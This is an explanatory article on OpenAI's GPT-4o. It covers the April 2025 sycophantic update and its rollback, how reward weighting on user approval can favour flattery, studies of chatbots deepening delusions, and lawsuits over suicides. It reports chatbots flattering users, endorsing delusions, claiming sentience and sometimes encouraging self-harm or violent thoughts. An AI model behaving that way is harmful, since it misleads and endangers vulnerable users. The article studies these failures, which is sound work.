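# GPT-4o: OpenAI's multimodal model, its sycophancy and its users' attachment to it (2024–2026)

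## What was GPT-4o, and why did an update make it flatter its users?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and kept it as the default in ChatGPT, its chat app, until August 2025. In April 2025 an update made the model flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Lawsuits over delusions and deaths followed, then a user protest against the model's removal. Researchers also found that a little extra training on one narrow task could make the model misbehave broadly. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in February 2026 and has announced that developers will lose access in January 2027.

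The "o" stands for "omni". ChatGPT's older voice mode used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third read the reply aloud. Transcription lost tone of voice and background noise, and the spoken reply could not include laughter or singing. OpenAI's release post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes the new model as a single neural network trained end to end on text, images and sound. GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, close to the pace of human conversation. The older voice mode averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

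GPT-4o was no better than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, as OpenAI acknowledged. It was better at other languages, vision and audio. It also ran twice as fast at half the price through the API, the paid interface developers use to add OpenAI's models to their own software. Free ChatGPT users got access too, though paying subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. At launch, the public could send text and images and get text back. The new voice mode did not reach subscribers until September.

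OpenAI released a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 18 July 2024, and it replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists its price as 15 cents per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 60 cents per million output tokens, more than 60% below GPT-3.5 Turbo. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared those prices with the $5 and $15 that OpenAI then charged for the full GPT-4o, which cost 33 times as much for input and 25 times as much for output.

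The name "GPT-4o" covers several models. Developers could use fixed, dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. App users got whatever version OpenAI was running at the time, and a separate API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, tracked that version. By 2 May 2025, OpenAI had shipped five major updates to the app's version, all aimed at personality and helpfulness, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems on the April episode. Any measurement of "GPT-4o" therefore applies to one version at one date. The version behind the scandal was in general use for about five days.

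### How OpenAI shaped the model's manner

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant with a recognisable manner. OpenAI describes post-training in two stages. In the first, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training process scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

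The scores come from separate reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts. It concedes that this is difficult and that every signal "has its quirks".

OpenAI reviews each new version before releasing it. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Safety tests, in early 2025, dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which they call a "vibe check" internally. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of users who keep the old one.

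### The update of April 2025

The fullest outside account of what went wrong is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o that spring, each made slightly differently, and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the reporters. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

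In the vibe check, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off because it dragged conversations out and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's good numbers than to its own specialists' unease.

OpenAI gives much the same account and calls the decision "the wrong call", but it says hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases users rather than what is accurate or good for them. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the concern never reached the formal review, but the Times account makes it seem less likely that OpenAI simply missed the problem. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch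 process had no test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Management had also overruled the testers' vibe checks, which were right in this case. Willison took OpenAI's passage on these checks as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on vibes.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started straight away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

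Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's explanation

The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting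 sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how a change of weights alone can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to approval, the total reward is

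(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score.

When approval has a weight of 0.1, the honest reply scores 0.76 and the flattering reply 0.54. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The order reverses when approval's weight, *w*, passes 0.375, the point where 0.8 − 0.4*w* equals 0.5 + 0.4*w*. Changing the weights is enough to favor the flattering reply, without anyone telling the model to flatter.

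The flipping point also depends on the question. It equals the honest reply's lead on the primary signal (here 0.3) divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on approval (0.5). In a maths problem the honest reply's lead is large, so approval needs a large weight for the flattering reply to win. When someone asks about a poem or a quarrel with a sister, the primary signal may hardly separate the two replies. If the honest reply's lead drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the flipping point falls to about 0.17. If OpenAI's signals behaved anything like this, a model could do well on maths and coding tests and still overpraise a cereal cafe.

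OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and it remains uncertain. Neither post gives the weights, the scores before and after, or the result of retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would come closest to settling the question. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were firmer, and said that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but this is still the company's own diagnosis rather than independent evidence.

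Outside research gives some support for this mechanism. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined preference datasets, the records of human choices between answers that developers use in post-training, and found that the preferred answers tended to be more sycophantic. These datasets were not OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but they showed the same tendency.

A later experiment provides some evidence against the idea that users reward flattery without limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans discussed economic decisions with a chatbot that ran on either GPT-4o or the later GPT-5.2. The researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic in some conversations. Participants rated that version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less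 likely to want it again. But these were three-minute chats about problems the researchers had set, whereas OpenAI's A/B testers, who liked HH, were talking about their own lives and work. The ordinary version was also already about as sycophantic as the market average.

### How sycophantic was the restored version?

OpenAI told users that the rollback had returned them to a version with "more balanced" behaviour. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version, a late-March update called GG inside the company, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding. Neither post-mortem gives a sycophancy score for GG or HH, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

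What exists instead is a set of comparisons between GPT-4o and other models, and they do not all concern the same GPT-4o.

OpenAI's own test used the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in the app. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, reports results on a fixed set of messages that resemble real ChatGPT traffic and might draw out a sycophantic reply. The most recent GPT-4o, as of August 2025, scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. The card does not explain the scale, so the ratio of nearly three to one between GPT-4o and the fast model is more useful than the scores themselves. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% rarer among paying users.

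These differences are large, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training, so it was testing the model on something close to what it had trained it to do. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that removing blatant flattery is a real improvement but objects that such training may in the long run produce flattery that people don't notice. The scores cannot rule that out, since a grader that misses subtle flattery would reward it too.

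*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit from Princeton, found a gap of similar size. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in early October 2025, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API names that tracked the app's versions (chatgpt-4o-latest for GPT-4o). Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user. Each of 14 opening messages, many of them conspiratorial or manic, was used once with each model in the app and once through the API, giving 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants rated every instance of praise or sycophancy from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong).

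| Average sycophancy per turn | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| In the ChatGPT app | 1.66 | 0.78 |
| Through the API | 1.98 | 0.77 |

The audit is small, with 14 conversations behind each figure, and the two assistants agreed poorly about what counted as sycophancy (their turn-by-turn scores had a correlation of about 0.2). But the gap in the app is roughly three times its standard error, and the study's main results hold with either grader. Of the four bad behaviours the team tracked, sycophancy shrank the least between the two models, and GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn. The app figure may understate GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations in the app to GPT-5 or a reasoning model.

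GPT-4o looks much less unusual when compared with other models. In May 2025, Cheng and colleagues compared eight models with human advice-givers on 3,027 open-ended personal questions. They list one of the models as "GPT-4o", without a snapshot date. On average, the eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, against 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, against 60%. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged the poster at fault, the models still sided with the poster in 42% of cases, and individual models ranged from 18% to 65%.

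In 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 fixed opening messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 54 other models from eight companies, and counted the arguments for and against whatever the user was already leaning towards. Every model gave more arguments in favour. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, averaged together, were more sycophantic than about 65% of the others, and there was no significant trend among models released since 2024. The GPT-4o they tested was probably not the version ChatGPT users had known, because the experiment ran in March 2026, after OpenAI had shut down chatgpt-4o-latest and left developers with snapshots from 2024. The study also gives reason for caution about such scores. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning by about a tenth of a standard deviation, whichever way they leaned, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the agreement.

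So the restored GPT-4o was probably two to three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, though I trust the direction of that difference more than its size. The API version of GPT-4o was fairly typical of its class of models, which were generally sycophantic.

One reason is that researchers usually test models through the API, while the public uses the app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on the API. They compared the two using 57,000 responses from four newer chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.3. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high, though DeepSeek's app was less sycophantic on one measure. The Princeton audit had found GPT-4o more sycophantic through the API, so no simple correction can convert API results into app results.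 Benchmarks also disagree. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one and the least on another, because one counts agreement with stated facts and the other counts tact where criticism was due.

Sycophancy did not end with GPT-4o. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark published in September, tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found them often sycophantic by default. A system prompt telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them colder in conversations that called for some warmth. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on those conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. A quick patch like the one OpenAI applied that Sunday night can therefore work, but it has side effects.

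### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first post-mortem had promised users a choice of default personalities.

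Some of this is easy to check. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes sycophancy scores. In May, OpenAI had admitted that its launch process did not yet include its research on emotional reliance, which it defined as attachment to the model strong enough to displace other relationships or duties. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included new tests for it. Users got a choice of personalities that autumn. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer soon after its release, it announced the change and described it as subtle. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the announcement: "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy". The announcement gave no figures, and the user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it had not appeared before.

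The promise to block launches is much harder to verify, since there is no public record of versions that OpenAI holds back. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

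## Did GPT-4o drive users into delusion or suicide?

GPT-4o very probably strengthened delusions that some of its users already had or were starting to form. It is still an open question whether the model caused psychosis or suicide in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

The evidence comes from clinicians and researchers, OpenAI's counts of troubled conversations, and lawsuits. Studies of patients and chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to people in crisis, but they mostly cover people who came to harm. OpenAI's counts indicate how many users are in distress but not why. A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, though a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that researchers don't otherwise see.

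The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot alone explain the best-known deaths. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who was the subject of the first suit, died on 11 April, about two weeks before the rollout began. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in early August, three months after the rollback. If GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, the versions OpenAI considered normal may also have been harmful.

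### Clinical reports and chat logs

The press uses "ChatGPT psychosis" to describe delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but the term is not a diagnosis. A delusion is a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

In 2025 journalists described users who had come to believe that a chatbot was sentient or had revealed a conspiracy to them. In a Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who report emotional harm from AI, has documented almost 300 cases. These cases show that the pattern exists, but they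 can't be used to calculate how common it is, because people contact a reporter or a support group when something has gone wrong.

Case reports give more detail about the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media held coded messages guiding him on a mission. Six weeks into treatment for a first psychotic episode, he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. By this account, his illness began before his heaviest chatbot use, though that use may have interfered with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s in a drug-induced manic episode. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

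The best attempt at a count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received behavioural health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, made their psychosis worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

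Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary things such as recipes. Early psychosis may make people especially vulnerable or, more simply, clinicians may ask more about recent habits when a patient first falls ill.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so a constant rate would also have put more than half the cases there. ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly, and press coverage gave doctors a reason to ask about chatbots, which could also have raised the count. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

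*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs and showed markers of sycophancy in more than 80%.

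The logs also contain 69 confirmed messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases. The logs are the most direct evidence that GPT-4o took part in building delusions. But the team left out logs without signs of delusion and had none from equally heavy users who stayed well. The 80% rate of sycophancy would be weaker evidence if the chatbot was just as sycophantic toward those users.

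### How a conversation could strengthen a false belief

The first step is agreement, which people treat as evidence that an idea is right. This is reasonable if the other party would disagree with a bad idea. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He assumes that ChatGPT would endorse a true discovery 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. Each endorsement then doubles the odds he gives his discovery. Five endorsements raise his estimate from 10% to 78%, and ten raise it to 99%.

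If ChatGPT endorses 80% of such ideas whether they are true or false, its agreement is no evidence, and he should have stayed at 10%. He also counted ten replies from one model reading one conversation as ten separate opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* formalizes this argument. It varies how sycophantic a simulated chatbot is and shows how even an ideally rational user can spiral into delusion. The result demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

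The belief can also grow during the conversation. Once ChatGPT has accepted a claim, the user's next message can build on it, and the next reply starts from the larger claim. *AI Psychosis* (2026) includes a paraphrased exchange in which a simulated user talks about a figure called Mira. GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, first writes that Mira "feels vivid already", and a dozen turns later it describes the experience as "deeply, unmistakably real". No single reply moves the conversation far. The example also shows that the problem was not limited to GPT-4o.

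Memory can carry the belief into the next conversation, where the model can treat details of the old story as established background. Without memory, a new chat gives the user something like a second opinion, because the model has not seen the earlier exchange. One participant in the chat-log study produced an effect similar to memory's by pasting a message that preserved the chatbot's persona into one conversation after another.

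Long conversations make the problem worse because a language model continues the text in front of it. After hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has played a prophet or a lover, another reply in that role fits the pattern. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In the chat logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may eventually prompt them.

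*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with the model's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts, known as hallucination. If this is right, the same reply could be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few.

### Tests on GPT-4o and later models

Experiments can hold the user's words fixed and change only the model, and early ones did this with scripts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 16 invented cases of 12 turns each and scored whether models confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or offered a safety intervention. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the same script of 30 daily messages, in which a stressed and sleep-deprived man slides towards psychosis. A fixed script makes the comparison fair, but unlike a real user,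 it doesn't react to what the chatbot writes.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Stanford group behind the chat-log study, comes closer to real use. It is built from 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions and harm. The researchers gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next message. GPT-5.1 scored the replies with a method that had matched human labels 77.9% of the time in earlier work.

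GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 50.3% of the relevant tests, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate than GPT-4o, at 64.1%, as did one version of Grok, at about 70%. GPT-4o's replies facilitated harm in 6.7% of the tests for that behaviour, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4.

The original chatbots had given delusional replies 86.2% of the time in these excerpts, far more often than GPT-4o did when the researchers ran it again. This gap doesn't show that the app was much worse, because the researchers had deliberately chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt would usually look better. The comparison between models is more reliable, though GPT-4o had written most of the histories and may have been more likely to continue in its own style.

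The same researchers tested the effect of length by restoring earlier messages to the start of the excerpts. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after accounting for similar behaviour earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.4, the improved model, also gave more delusional replies when histories were longer. A safety test of one or two messages could therefore miss much of the risk.

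These experiments provide good evidence that GPT-4o responded to delusional users more dangerously than some other models, but they measure only the replies, not their effects on people.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

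OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. 0.07% of that is about 490,000 people a week, and 0.15% is just over a million.

OpenAI published no comparison group, so its figures cannot show how many of these users would have been in distress anyway. If 0.07% of similar people who never use a chatbot showed the same signs in a given week, OpenAI's figure would be no reason to think that ChatGPT adds any cases. If the share among non-users were 0.03%, ChatGPT might be causing the excess, or people in crisis might be more likely to open it. Even equal rates would not prove ChatGPT harmless, since it could help some users and harm others.

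The estimates also covered ChatGPT as a whole, not GPT-4o alone, and GPT-5 had been the default since August. Bergson and colleagues write that OpenAI's 0.07% "converges" with their finding of 0.013%, but the rough similarity is weak confirmation because OpenAI's figure covers signs in a week of chats and theirs covers cases that clinicians documented over more than three years.

### Raine v. OpenAI

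Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The parents allege that it became his "confidant and therapist", encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him. They also allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

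In their suit, the Raines treat ChatGPT as a defective product. They claim that its design made it unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI did not warn users or parents about risks it knew of or should have known of. They bring both the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and under negligence, which does. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch ahead of Google.

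In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm before he began using it. The number of referrals means little without the rest of the conversation, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they would also have made him more vulnerable to what ChatGPT wrote.

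### The cases that followed

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Their lawyers then asked for one judge to handle these suits and the Raine case together. According to the petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), all eight cases concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards. Only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were minors.

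| Person | Age | Harm the suit attributes to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 elsewhere in the petition) | Death by suicide |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts |
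| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusional disorder |

The Soelberg case involves harm to someone who was not using ChatGPT. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit that month, alleging that GPT-4o told him that he was not crazy and that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and eventually convinced him that his mother was one of them.

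OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that suit because the state case was so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, letting the suit continue without deciding whether GPT-4o caused either death. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other.

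The San Francisco court granted the coordination petition on 3 February 2026, bringing 12 cases together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and motions, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen suits by July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

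The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families answer that design choices OpenAI made, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects.

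Not all of the newest cases concern GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026, four people or families filed private suits in San Francisco. Two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with AI-induced psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). The same lawyers represent the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon with no history of mental illness, who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March.

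OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so Habib was almost certainly talking to a later model by then. If his family's account is right, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that they cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it tried to make users dependent.

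### What would separate cause from coincidence?

The most helpful evidence would come from a study that followed heavy ChatGPT users and similar people who rarely use it, then compared how many in each group developed psychosis for the first time. Researchers would need to record participants' mental health at the start, since becoming ill may itself lead people to turn to a chatbot.

OpenAI could go further by randomly assigning users to GPT-4o or a less sycophantic model. Because the assignment is random, any reliable difference in later signs of psychosis would be caused by the model. If 0.07% of GPT-4o users showed such signs each week and the other model cut that rate by a fifth, a standard test would need about 500,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university could not run a test that large, but each group would be less than a thousandth of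 ChatGPT's weekly audience. Suicide is rarer, so a test for it would need far more users.

The full chat log is better evidence about an individual death than any average. Investigators could use it to check whether a delusion or suicidal plan appeared before the chatbot encouraged it, how often the replies encouraged or discouraged it, and whether the person acted on them. Medical records and accounts from friends and family would be needed to establish what happened outside the chats. The Raines' quotations and OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals come from the same chat history, and a court can examine all of it.

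Comparing versions of GPT-4o would show which changes made its replies more dangerous. Outsiders cannot run either of the versions that ChatGPT users had in April 2025, but OpenAI could run both on the same chat histories, if it kept them, and publish the results.

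## Why did users fight to keep GPT-4o, and how was it retired?

Some users fought to keep GPT-4o because they felt attached to it as a friend or partner, some because they had built their work around it, and many because they objected to losing a model they had chosen and paid for. Their protest brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 but did not prevent its retirement six months later.

### Early evidence of attachment

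In GPT-4o's system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI had warned that users might come to rely on the model emotionally. Some early testers had talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it. OpenAI thought such bonds might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of chatbots' emotional and social effects on users. In the first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (free choice, set personal topics or set impersonal topics). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people,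 problematic use and emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it).

On average, participants finished slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it than lighter users with similar starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were getting lonelier may have talked more.

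For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though the advantage faded with heavy use. This comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide, because it adjusts for daily use, which the assignment itself had probably affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.35 for the text group. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the trial provides little evidence about the intense attachment that surfaced later.

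The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at people who already used ChatGPT. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users of the voice mode in November 2024. Both heavy and ordinary users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. The respondents had volunteered through a pop-up, so they may not have been typical. Still, OpenAI had evidence nine months before it removed GPT-4o that changing a model could upset people.

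### The removal and return of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, but kept it available through the API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Altman gave way within days, but only for paying users. In a Reddit post that Willison reproduces, he promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage before deciding how long to support it. On 12 August he announced that all paid users had it again, and that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice".

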